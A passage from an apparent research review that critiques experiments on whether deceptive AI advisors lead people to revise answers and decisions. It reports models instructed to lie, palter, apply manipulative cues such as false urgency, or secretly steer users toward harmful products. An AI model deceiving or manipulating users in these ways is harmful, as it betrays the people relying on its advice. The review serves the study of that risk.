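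Costello and colleagues also varied whether the model was allowed to mislead. In one experiment GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, could lie while promoting a theory, and in the next it had to use accurate and truthful arguments. The model argued for the same conclusion in both, so a difference in revision suggests that freedom to make false claims makes it more persuasive. The comparison doesn't show what an honest assistant would do, because a model that picks out only the true facts favouring a false theory is paltering, and both conditions may then be deceptive. The two versions were also separate experiments, so differences between the samples could have contributed to the result. Other researchers tell one assistant to be truthful and another to mislead, which changes the conclusion and the honesty of the argument at the same time.

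Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a hidden goal in both conditions. In one, they also told it to use manipulative cues from a list of eight, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. If users revised their decisions more in that condition, it would show that the cues had an effect beyond that of the hidden goal. This would be weak evidence about lying, because an appeal to guilt need not contain a false statement. If users revised their decisions equally in both conditions, the hidden goal could be responsible for all of the revision.

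To test the effect of a hidden goal, researchers need an assistant without one for comparison. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a neutral assistant with one that secretly earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics. For a shopper, this is probably the most useful comparison because it shows what could happen if her assistant secretly worked for a seller.

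It is hard to tell how much of the difference between a neutral assistant and one with a hidden goal is harm. Suppose 30 of 100 people would choose a harmful option on their own, 15 would after talking to a neutral assistant, and 45 would after talking to one with a hidden goal. The results for the two assistants differ by 30 people, but 15 of those reflect the neutral assistant's help. Sabour and colleagues had no group that decided without an assistant, so they can't separate the help from the harm. Their neutral assistant may also have had biases, as they acknowledge, and more than a quarter of financial decisions shifted to a harmful option after people talked to it. The assistants with hidden goals also reasoned about the user's beliefs and vulnerabilities before replying, and the researchers don't describe this step for the neutral assistant.

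### Other differences between the conditions

When an advisor always disagrees with people on a two-option question, those who are wrong get true advice and those who are right get false advice. The two groups may differ in knowledge, and they have often answered different questions. In a preliminary test by Jones and colleagues, 88% of people got the easiest question right and 19% got the hardest right.

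Suppose 100 people answer each of those two questions and an advisor contradicts every answer. Of the 93 people who get true advice, 81 get it on the hard question. Of the 107 who get false advice, 88 get it on the easy one. If people switch 80% of the time on the hard question and 50% of the time on the easy one, whatever the advisor argues, the switch rate is 76% for true advice and 55% for false advice. True advice then appears more persuasive by 21 percentage points, even though its truth had no effect.

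Jones and colleagues allow for differences between questions in their statistical models, and in three of their four experiments they randomly chose whether the last conversation would be about a question the participant had got right or wrong. But someone who knows the right answer may also know why it is right. Costello and colleagues avoid this problem by recruiting people who are unsure and randomly assigning which side the AI argues, so that similar people hear each side. However, a person who rates a theory at 55 out of 100, the average in their first experiment, has hardly made a decision to reopen, so their results are better evidence about how people form views than about how they revisit them.

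Researchers also influence the switch rate by choosing questions that people feel more or less sure about at the start. Jones and colleagues ended their first two experiments with questions people felt unsure about and the third with the correct answer people were surest of, so initial confidence averaged 21% and 23% in the first two and 95% in the third. A reader who compared the switch rates across these experiments could mistake the effect of confidence for an effect of deception. In the fourth experiment, the researchers drew the early and final questions from the same pool, and confidence averaged 89% and 90%.

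Message length and style are harder to control. In the same experiment, the model's messages had a median length of 237 characters and the human persuaders' messages 56, so comparing the two partly means comparing long arguments with short ones. Across the experiments, models also used mathematics more when defending true answers and acknowledged the other person's point more often when defending false ones. A researcher could require the same length and style in both conditions, but this might remove part of the effect. If a true answer is convincing because a short calculation proves it, forbidding calculations would hide that advantage.

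If people talk to the same assistant several times, an assistant that is always right differs from one that is always wrong in its record as well as in the truth of its current claim. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated the truth advantage only from first conversations, before the assistant had a record, and from final conversations in which the claim's truth varied independently of the record. This left 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant. They were less careful in another planned comparison, which tested whether a good record made advisors more persuasive. About 80% of its first conversations involved a true claim, but only half of its final ones did, and the researchers concede that they designed this baseline poorly.

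Models also sometimes refuse to deceive. In Jones and colleagues' data, models gave up their assigned position in 8.0% of conversations when it was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 when it was true. One puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day accounted for 48% of these concessions. In Costello and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 refused much more often. It promoted the conspiracy theory as instructed in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%.

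Keeping such conversations in the analysis may make deception look weak because the model often didn't attempt it, but dropping them may remove the participants who resisted best. Models defending false answers conceded in 11.0% of conversations with people who disagreed at the start, compared with 2.6% with people who agreed. When Jones and colleagues removed just 12 of the 677 conversations because the model had conceded, the odds ratio for the truth advantage fell from about 1.7 to 1.5 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

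Costello and colleagues took a better approach by judging compliance from the model's first substantive message, so a long argument with the participant couldn't affect the verdict. For the experiment with the accuracy rule, they also compared only the 740 of 818 conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction. This keeps the two groups similar, but it relies on an estimate of what the model would have done under an instruction it never received.

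### Checking the messages and the participants

Researchers need to check what a model said, because it may not deceive when told to and may say false things even when told to be honest. Jones and colleagues found false statements in 94% of conversations in which a model defended a false answer and in 7% of those in which it defended a true one. Costello and colleagues checked individual claims instead. They found that 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it promoted a conspiracy theory and 4.5% when it argued against one. With the accuracy rule, the figures were 5.9% and 4.0%. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because Jones and colleagues counted a whole conversation even if it contained only one false statement.

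The same instruction can also lead some models to make far more false claims than others. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, the share of claims that were false ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5.2 to 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Averaging results across such models therefore gives little information about the effect of any particular amount of lying.

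Researchers also need to check the honest condition for false statements. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, the model made a false statement in 4.8% of the conversations in which it defended a true answer. Many of these came from a question about whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The model argued for the right answer but said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm tall at that scale, when the correct height is about 0.04 mm. Human persuaders made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer, so they are a poor example of honest advice.

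Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's responses when they had asked it to use them and in 8.8% when they hadn't. The conditions therefore differed as intended, but the honest one still contained some manipulation. They checked only the public policy conversations, and they looked for manipulative cues, not whether the model's factual claims were true.

Researchers should also check whether participants suspect a trick, because suspicion alone may lead them to reopen a decision. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about ulterior motives, but some participants in the financial scenarios mentioned them. None did so after talking to the neutral assistant, compared with 13.2% for the assistant with a hidden goal and 28.9% for the one that also had a list of tactics. Unprompted comments probably understate suspicion, while a direct question may create it. Researchers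 could ask an open question first and a direct one afterwards. They shouldn't simply exclude suspicious participants, since this would remove more people from the deceptive condition and leave the most trusting ones.

### Comparisons with text, people and no AI

Researchers use static text to find out what the conversation adds, because a deceptive assistant and an honest one can have different effects without either being more effective than text alone. Jones and colleagues used one-line hints for this purpose in their third experiment, and Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided information cards. In their finance and health studies, three cards favoured one option and three criticised the other. They presented the cards as summaries of search results for public policy, analysts' opinions for finance and focus-group reviews for health. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because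 people liked reading reviews, and this may be one reason the model looked weaker in that domain.

Comparisons with human advisors are harder to interpret, because a gap between human and AI advisors may reflect differences in knowledge and effort as well as trust in machines. Jones and colleagues recruited other participants as persuaders and gave them the same instructions as the model, but they often knew little about the question. They also failed to argue for their assigned position in 9.1% of conversations, compared with 3.5% for the models across all four experiments.

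Researchers need a group without any intervention to see what would have happened anyway. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a study of witness interviews, compared a generative chatbot, a chatbot with a fixed script, a survey and no intervention. People who talked to the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group. The survey also raised confidence, and its result did not differ significantly from the generative chatbot's. Without the survey group, the researchers might have attributed the effect to the chatbot when survey questions can also produce it.

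Costello and colleagues did not include a control group that had no relevant conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who discussed an unrelated topic. That is a good reason when the outcome is belief, but it is less convincing when the outcome is whether people revisit a decision, because a person may do so without changing her belief.

### Consent, warnings and low stakes

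Ethics rules limit how realistic these experiments can be. Jones and colleagues stated in the consent form that the study required some deception, and their instructions warned that the advisor "may not always be correct" and asked participants to think critically. The warning may have led people to reconsider answers they would otherwise have left alone, and it could weaken false reassurance in particular. Because everyone received the warning, it can't by itself explain a difference between conditions, but we also can't tell how large its effect was.

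Other features probably make people less likely to reconsider. Akbulut and colleagues told participants they were testing a new investment or health platform, and invented the funds and supplements. Sabour and colleagues asked people to imagine being a user with a given problem and budget, and to choose among products without brand names. These designs protect participants and remove brand loyalty, but they also remove much of what makes people revisit a decision in real life, such as a bill or a friend's bad experience with the same product.

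Low stakes can make participants less likely to reconsider a decision but more likely to revise it. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers, so participants had little reason to work through an argument and little to lose by accepting it. The woman with the health plan has more reason to check, though she may also be more reluctant to admit that she chose badly. Akbulut and colleagues let participants give up part of a small bonus, which gave the choice a financial consequence that a rating on a scale lacks, but they could not ethically expose anyone to real harm. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, but this may have removed some of the people whom an assistant could mislead most easily.

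After the experiment, researchers tell participants about the deception. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. Costello and colleagues added a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims from the first. Debriefing usually ends the deception within the same session, so researchers can't wait a month to see whether a falsely reassured person reopens her decision. The ethical duty to correct falsehoods quickly is one reason experiments provide so little evidence about the lasting effects of reassurance.

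### Why simulated users cannot replace people

Simulated users seem to offer a way around these limits, since they don't need to be debriefed. *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used language models as both assistant and user in a reading comprehension task. The assistant told the truth, subtly misled the user or argued for a wrong answer. Deceptive assistants reduced the user models' accuracy by up to 23% compared with a truthful one, and giving the user model more of the passage partly protected it. This shows that one model can mislead another, but not how often a person would reconsider, because people bring earlier choices, doubts and limited patience to a conversation.

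A study of whether users revisit a decision needs a believable first decision, which is what language models were worst at producing in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026). The paper reports that every model tested failed to reproduce people's initial stances. Without the real stances, the simulated changes of belief differed significantly from human ones. Some models came close when the researchers supplied realistic starting positions, but this did not guarantee that their positions would stay realistic in later rounds.

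Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a parallel experiment on 290 people. In some scenarios the AI had a reason to hide information, such as when it played a sales agent who could earn more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable. The simulated users' personalities strongly affected the outcomes, but with real people the AI's characteristics mattered much more, especially whether it revealed some of its reasoning. However, the researchers gave half of the simulated users low agreeableness, while only 25 of the 290 people scored low on it, so personality had less chance to show an effect among the humans.

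Other evidence also suggests that simulations exaggerate effects. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but with effect sizes two to three times as large as those in people. The assistant may also behave differently when its user is a program. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real participants, in both of their model conditions.

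Simulations are useful for testing instructions before an experiment, or for finding questions where a model refuses to deceive. They can't measure how often people revisit their decisions, because a simulated user returns to its earlier answer only when the researcher's program makes it.

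## A single true or false message against a user's first answer

In the simplest judge-advisor experiments, an AI system sends a single message about the person's first answer. The earliest messages gave a verdict without reasons. Later researchers added written explanations and then whole conversations, so we can compare the three to see how much the reasons contribute.

### Bare verdicts

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested whether people change their moral choices to fit what an AI system tells them about themselves. For each of ten pairs of patients, 91 participants chose who should receive a donor kidney. One patient in each pair had a life expectancy of 20 years and no dependents, and the other had four dependents and a life expectancy of 1 to 19 years. Participants then read that, according to an AI model, they cared a lot about either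 life expectancy or dependents. There was no model, and the researchers had assigned the messages at random. When participants judged the same pairs again in a new order, their choices hardly changed.

In two further experiments, people received the false assessment before they had made any choices. In one, with 322 people, those told that they put life expectancy first favoured the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% in a group that received no assessment. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the other, with 369 people, the figures were 45% and 40%, a difference well within chance. The same assessment had a clear effect when the researchers attributed it to expert psychologists, raising the figure to 60%. Telling people that they cared most about dependents had no detectable effect in either experiment.

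Chan and colleagues suggest that people who had already made ten choices had settled on a rule and were harder to influence. This is plausible, but the later experiments also used more varied patients and a more strongly worded message. Only the first experiment gave participants an earlier decision to revisit, and it was a weak test because the message described their values without saying that any of their choices was wrong. The website also let participants review and change their answers. This was a rare chance to see people revisit decisions unprompted, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

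Three years later, *Right, No Matter Why* told people directly whether a claim was true. It asked 300 people to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). One group then read that, based on data the system had collected, the statement was likely to be true, or likely to be false. The verdict was wrong for five of the ten statements. A second group also received a vague or irrelevant explanation. For example, a verdict on whether diabetics can eat sweets came with a remark about cucumbers. A third group received a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

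The paper gives results for each statement. The table averages them over the five wrong verdicts and the five right ones.

| Message | Moved toward a wrong verdict | Moved toward a right verdict | Switched sides after a wrong verdict | Switched sides after a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55% | 60% | 26% | 23% |
| Verdict and poor explanation | 59% | 61% | 25% | 25% |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 72% | 66% | 37% | 34% |

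More than half of the participants moved toward a bare verdict, at similar rates whether it was right or wrong. The small gaps between right and wrong verdicts don't mean much, since they involve different statements. The percentages cover everyone who saw a verdict, so they combine successful challenges with cases where people already agreed and became surer. "Switched sides" includes people who began with no opinion and adopted the system's.

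Advice with a poor explanation persuaded people about as well as advice with none. Of the people who received poor explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice in their written comments, yet between 41% and 79% of the group had moved toward it, depending on the statement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their answers because they have examined the reasons. Plausible explanations were more persuasive. Before any wrong advice, the majority was right about three of the five statements. It was still right about all three after a verdict with no explanation, but wrong about all three after a plausible explanation.

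These experiments come from an early stage of the research. The first involved no AI, the second used fixed texts, and participants could not ask questions in either. The experiments are still useful as a baseline. *Right, No Matter Why* recommends that later studies include a group that sees only a verdict, because much of an argument's apparent effect may come from the verdict alone.

### Verdicts with explanations

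*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest experiment with such a group. In it, 589 people each judged 20 news headlines, giving 11,780 ratings in total. They rated how true each headline seemed, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw a message from an AI system and could revise their answer on a slider that started at their first rating. For 289 people the message was only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and for the other 300 it included an explanation. About half of the verdicts each person saw were deceptive.

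The researchers used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to write one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines, 17 of them true. For a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland, the deceptive explanation was that he had only visited troops in Germany.

Each honest message contained a correct verdict and a supporting explanation, but some of these explanations contained mistakes. One described Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's deputy secretary-general when he was its secretary-general. The experiment is therefore a better comparison of correct and incorrect verdicts than of accurate and inaccurate explanations.

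The table shows average final ratings, calculated from the paper's regression results, and how far ratings moved when people saw an explanation.

| Headline and verdict | Final rating, verdict only | Final rating, with explanation | Average change, with explanation | Change as a share of the distance available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest verdict ("false") | 1.68 | 1.61 | 0.39 | about 40% |
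| False headline, deceptive verdict ("true") | 2.39 | 2.64 | 0.68 | about 23% |
| True headline, honest verdict ("true") | 3.62 | 3.77 | 0.54 | about 31% |
| True headline, deceptive verdict ("false") | 2.61 | 2.36 | 0.94 | about 42% |

Without an explanation, a deceptive verdict left ratings of false headlines 0.71 points higher than an honest verdict did. With an explanation, the gap grew to 1.03 points. For true headlines, deceptive verdicts left ratings lower than honest ones did, by 1.01 points without explanations and 1.41 points with them.

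The paper's text gives larger figures for true headlines, −1.72 for the bare verdict and −0.72 for the addition of an explanation. These are interaction terms, the difference between the effect on true headlines and the effect on false ones. The effect on true headlines is therefore the interaction term plus the effect on false headlines, which for the bare verdict is 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01.

Deceptive explanations were better at making people doubt true headlines than at making them accept false ones. After a deceptive explanation, the average rating for false headlines was 2.64, below the midpoint of 3, so people still leaned toward disbelieving them. The average for true headlines was also below the midpoint, so people leaned toward disbelieving those too.

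### How often people revised

Danry and colleagues measured how far ratings moved by averaging the absolute difference between each first and second rating. They don't report what share of ratings changed, although the title of their paper says that deceptive explanations lead people to change their beliefs "more often" than honest ones.

An average change of 0.94 points doesn't show how many people changed their answers. Nearly everyone could have moved by about one point, or fewer than a quarter could have moved all the way from one end of the scale to the other while the rest left the slider alone. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could count the revisions, but that count would leave out people who reconsidered their answer and kept it.

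Another problem with the claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones is that honest explanations often have less room to change a user's rating. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on a 1-to-5 scale can move up only one point when an honest system says it is true, but can move down three when a deceptive system says it is false. Because people tend to start out closer to the truth, deceptive messages contradict them more often and can move them further.

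The published averages allow a rough correction. If nearly all movement was toward the verdict, undoing the change recovers the average first rating. For true headlines, this gives 3.77 − 0.54 = 3.23 among people who saw honest explanations and 2.36 + 0.94 = 3.30 among those who saw deceptive ones. For false headlines, it gives 2.00 and 1.96, respectively. The estimates in each pair are close, as they should be if both groups gave similar first ratings and rarely moved away from the verdict.

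On this estimate, ratings of a false headline started at about 2. An honest verdict lowered them by about 0.4 of a possible one point, while a deceptive verdict raised them by about 0.7 of a possible three. As the last column of the table shows, the verdict "false" moved ratings about 40% of the available distance whether it was honest or deceptive, and the verdict "true" moved them between 23% and 31%. The result therefore looks more like a general readiness to doubt headlines than a special power of deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations persuade because they are novel or emotional, as false news often is, but they did not test this. They also did not plan the comparison in their preregistration, the public record of an analysis that researchers file in advance.

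### Logical validity as a defence

Danry and colleagues also asked whether people resist explanations that don't support their conclusions. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. The deceptive explanation that Biden had never visited troops in Poland is untrue but valid, because if it were true, the headline about his visit would have to be false. An invalid explanation accompanied the false headline that Anthony Fauci, the American public health official, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The explanation was that he had received an honour for his HIV research, which wouldn't establish that he had won that prize.

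For false headlines, the boost from a deceptive message was 0.35 points smaller when the explanation was invalid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. The paper concludes that deceptive explanations are less credible when their logic is faulty, and recommends teaching people to spot faulty logic.

This idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only 11 false headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation, and the preprint's list of headlines shows that four of these explanations were valid and seven invalid. The headlines with invalid explanations included claims that former vice president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantanamo Bay and that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce. Those with valid explanations included a claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. People may have resisted the invalid explanations because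 the headlines were more outlandish, rather than because the logic was flawed. A better test would give some participants a valid explanation and others an invalid one for the same headline.

Even if the effect is real, it offers only partial protection. In Danry and colleagues' regression results, deceptive messages raised ratings of false headlines by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid and by 0.57 when it was invalid. This seems to conflict with their discussion, which reports no effect of invalid deceptive explanations on belief in false headlines. Both figures are uncertain because the paper describes an analysis of people who saw explanations, but the number of ratings it reports also includes ratings from people who saw only verdicts.

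A deceiver could also easily get around this defence by giving a false reason that supports the conclusion, because checking validity only shows whether the conclusion follows from the reason. If an assistant falsely tells the woman with the health plan that her medicine isn't on the list of covered drugs, it follows that the plan doesn't cover it, and she can find the lie only by looking at the list.

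An exploratory analysis in the preprint suggests that appearance mattered more. The researchers had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, estimate how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its verdict. Deceptive explanations with higher scores moved beliefs further, for both true and false headlines. GPT-4's estimates of how true the explanations would seem were not significantly related to belief. Because the estimates came from a model, this is only indirect evidence of how participants reasoned.

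### Knowledge, trust and cognitive reflection

Danry and colleagues asked participants how knowledgeable they were about each topic. They report that participants who rated their knowledge higher believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation, and suggest that overconfidence may be the reason.

The full results support a milder conclusion. With honest explanations, people who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher rated false headlines 0.18 points lower. The difference was 0.16 points with bare deceptive verdicts and 0.05 with deceptive explanations. Deceptive explanations thus removed most of the advantage that people who felt knowledgeable otherwise had, but didn't leave them more deceived than everyone else. People also rated their knowledge after judging the headline, and possibly after reading the AI's message. If so, a detailed false explanation could have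 made some of them feel better informed.

Trust in AI had a clearer relationship with belief. For each standard deviation increase in trust, the gap in belief between deceptive and honest bare verdicts widened by 0.35 points on false headlines and 0.23 on true ones. Adding an explanation didn't significantly change this pattern, so people who trusted AI more were also more vulnerable to explained verdicts. But participants answered the trust questions at the end of the experiment, after 20 messages from the system, so some may have reported high trust because the messages had convinced them.

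*Right, No Matter Why* found only weak to moderate correlations between trust and changes of opinion, and these tended to be weaker when explanations were plausible. Its explanation is that people rely on a system's reputation when they have little else to judge, and otherwise assess the argument. Danry and colleagues' results don't show the same decline. Neither experiment varied how trustworthy the system seemed, so neither can show whether trust leads people to follow advice.

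Scores on the cognitive reflection test didn't significantly change the effect of deceptive messages. But the test had only three questions, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from scoring higher. If there is no benefit, the reason may be that a confident verdict stops even reflective people from thinking the question through.

### The pilot and the preprint

The three versions of this research should not be counted as three confirmations. The group ran a pilot in 2022 with 128 people, and its title called deceptive AI systems "just as convincing" as honest ones. The later titles say deception is more convincing, but the rough correction above fits the pilot's title better.

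The preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. Of these people, 589 judged headlines and the rest judged trivia, such as whether the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. The 2025 paper focuses on the 589 who judged headlines and includes the trivia results in its appendix.

Explanations made deception more powerful for only one of the two kinds of material tested. On the other, trivia, a deceptive verdict without an explanation had a large effect. False statements ended at 3.48 after the system called them true and 2.29 after it called them false, while true statements ended at 2.43 after it called them false and 3.81 after it called them true. Adding an explanation did not significantly change these results.

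The preprint suggests that people care less about trivia and don't need reasons to accept an answer. It may also be that most people have no idea how many elevators the Empire State Building has, so they have little basis for rejecting a verdict or judging an explanation. They do have views about which political headlines are likely to be true, and a system may have to give them a reason to set those views aside.

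The preprint also misreports the result on logical validity. It says invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, but the number it reports is negative. The 2025 paper corrects this error.

### Conversations in a paid quiz

In a conversation, a user can raise objections and an assistant can answer them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, studied such conversations in a quiz that paid for correct answers. Earlier versions of the paper listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.

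Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with another participant and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chat partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random for each question. Human partners earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

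| Persuader | Final answers that matched a true claim | Final answers that matched a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude persuaded people more often than the paid humans did, by 10.3 percentage points for false claims and 3.5 for true ones. There was less room for a lead on true claims because the humans had already reached 85%. Liu and colleagues analyzed the messages and suggest that Claude may have done better because it expressed more conviction. People accepted anywhere from one to all ten of Claude's answers.

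Much of the gap between 88.6% and 45.7% reflects what people already knew rather than an advantage of arguing for the truth. As Liu and colleagues describe the design, participants gave no answer before the chat, so the percentages count everyone who chose the persuader's answer, including those who would have chosen it anyway. If 70% of people would get a question right by themselves, then 70% already agree with a persuader who argues for the truth, and only 30% with one who argues for the falsehood.

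The baseline is the performance of people who worked alone. The effect of Claude's true claims is the 88.6% following rate minus these people's accuracy, and the effect of its false claims is the 45.7% following rate minus their error rate. Both effects are about 17 percentage points if people working alone are right 71.5% of the time. If they were right only 60% of the time, true claims would raise accuracy by 29 points and false claims would raise the error rate by 6. If they were right 80% of the time, the increases would be 9 and 26 points. So with the same 43-point gap in following rates, true claims could have a larger effect than false ones, an equal effect or a smaller one.

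Liu and colleagues show that Claude made people more accurate on the quiz than the solo group when it argued for right answers, and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. People who stood to lose money could still be deceived. However, because participants gave no first answer, the experiment shows how an assistant influences a decision as people make it, not whether they would revisit one they had already made.

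### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Prior knowledge is less of a problem in Costello and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. When the model was free to mislead, arguing for a theory raised belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. There was no sign that the truth had an advantage, even though nearly all the theories were false and participants could ask for evidence.

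Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the gains in belief by about two-thirds. More than three-quarters of its claims were accurate even without that instruction, so much of the persuasion seems to have come from a minority of false claims. This makes sense for conspiracy theories, because the model can truthfully say that governments have kept secrets, but it needs a document or a witness to argue for a specific plot. If none exists, it has to invent one. The instruction may also have made the model's tone more cautious, which could account for part of the drop.

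The remaining third of the effect may come largely from paltering, which a company would miss if it checked its assistant only for false statements.

GPT-4o rarely said anything false when it argued against a theory, so the accuracy rule removed much less from those arguments. Requiring accuracy therefore weakens the case for a false theory far more than the case against it, which creates a truth advantage. This advantage comes from limiting what the assistant may say and doesn't require users to get better at detecting falsehoods.

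Refusals like GPT-5.2's can produce a similar advantage. They protect people as long as the model keeps refusing, but they don't show how the same people would respond to a model that complies.

### Why the studies disagree about a truth advantage

Danry and colleagues report that deception persuades more than honesty, but Liu and colleagues found that people followed true claims far more often than false ones. Costello and colleagues found no difference until they required accuracy. These findings disagree partly because of measurement, and an invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce all three results.

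Suppose 100 people answer a question with two options, and 70 get it right. An assistant then gives everyone either true or false advice. In either case, 40% of the people it contradicts switch answers.

| Measure | True advice | False advice | Which seems more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted people who switch | 12 of 30 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | Neither |
| All people who change their answer | 12 of 100 | 28 of 100 | False advice |
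| All people who end up with the advised answer | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 | True advice |

The average change that Danry and colleagues report resembles the second measure, because it includes people who already agreed with the system and had little reason to change their minds. The quiz percentages are an example of the third. Only the first measure compares people who faced the same choice between their own answer and the assistant's. Even with that measure, people who start out right may differ from those who start out wrong (see the previous section).

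Measurement probably doesn't explain everything, because people in the three studies also differed in how much knowledge they had to resist false claims. Someone who is sure of a quiz answer has a reason to reject a false argument, and money at stake if she doesn't. Costello and colleagues' participants had no firm views, so they had little basis for rejecting false claims. This would make false claims less persuasive in the quiz than in the conversations about conspiracies, even if both groups were equally careful.

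The effect of a message also depends on whether people can check its claim without leaving the conversation. Many of Jones and colleagues' reasoning questions have a short proof that a participant can follow, which may help explain the modest and uncertain truth advantage they found. A claim about a secret government programme, or about what NATO said last week, has no such proof. Readers can judge only whether it sounds plausible and whether to believe the source, and a fluent false explanation can sound plausible and make its source seem credible.

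## Repeated advice and whether users learn to check it

Regular users of an assistant can judge a new claim partly by how its earlier claims turned out. If the woman with the health plan has caught her assistant in several errors, she has good reason to look up what it says about her medicine. Jones and colleagues tested whether people become more careful in this way. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls.)

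Participants then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, one at a time, and answered each again. The experimenters chose the five, and the other 25 answers stayed as they were. Someone who realised in the fourth conversation that the advisor was unreliable also couldn't return to what it had told her in the second. The experiments therefore measure only whether people revise an answer when asked to reconsider it, not whether they choose to go back to one.

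### With and without the correct answers

In Experiment 1, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The assistant built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others and never with the rest. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in two. After each conversation, participants were told the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed, and it was right about half the time regardless of its record. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but didn't tell them the correct answers.

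| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Final switch rate with feedback (Experiment 1) | Final switch rate without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, participants relied more on assistants with better records. Switch rates differed significantly between the always-right and never-right assistants, but neither differed significantly from the rate for the assistant that was right half the time. Without feedback, an assistant that had argued for four false answers in a row was as persuasive as one that had argued for four true ones.

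Feedback seems to have worked mostly by lowering trust in the bad assistant. The always-right assistant did only slightly better with feedback than without it, while the never-right assistant did much worse. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting AI advisors and mainly learn to trust them less. With switch rates already near 90%, trust had little room to grow.

Even the 61% is high, about 21 percentage points above the average chance baseline of 40%.

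People's learned distrust also protected them less when they felt unsure. In the early conversations, which were about answers they had given with great confidence, the switch rate with the never-right assistant fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. It rose to 61% on the last question, where they were less confident. For the woman with the health plan, catching the assistant's errors on topics she knows well would give her only limited protection when it talks about insurance.

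More distrust would not have made participants more accurate on that last question, because the record no longer predicted whether the assistant was right.

People showed no detectable learning without feedback, which is surprising because earlier studies with simpler advice had found that people could learn without it. In one of these, participants estimated the years of historical events. Nobody needs feedback to see that an advisor who dates the American constitution to 1450 knows little history. A question with two options gives fewer such clues, because the wrong option often looks as reasonable as the right one, and an assistant that argues in full sentences can explain away whatever looks odd.

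People in earlier research also judged advisors by agreement, trusting those who confidently agreed with them. This works for someone who is usually right. Jones and colleagues made agreement uninformative by having participants discuss equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with the assistant agreeing exactly half the time. That makes the comparison cleaner, but probably makes learning harder than it would be for a user who knows the subject and notices that the assistant keeps contradicting her.

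However, everyday feedback is much worse than the feedback in Experiment 1. The woman may find out months later that her plan doesn't cover a medicine, and by then she may not remember who told her it did. Questions about careers or relationships may never get a clear answer.

### False challenges to confident answers

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in motivation or attitudes to AI. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder in the last conversation by using the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). In that conversation, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was from a correct answer to a wrong one. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line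 hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

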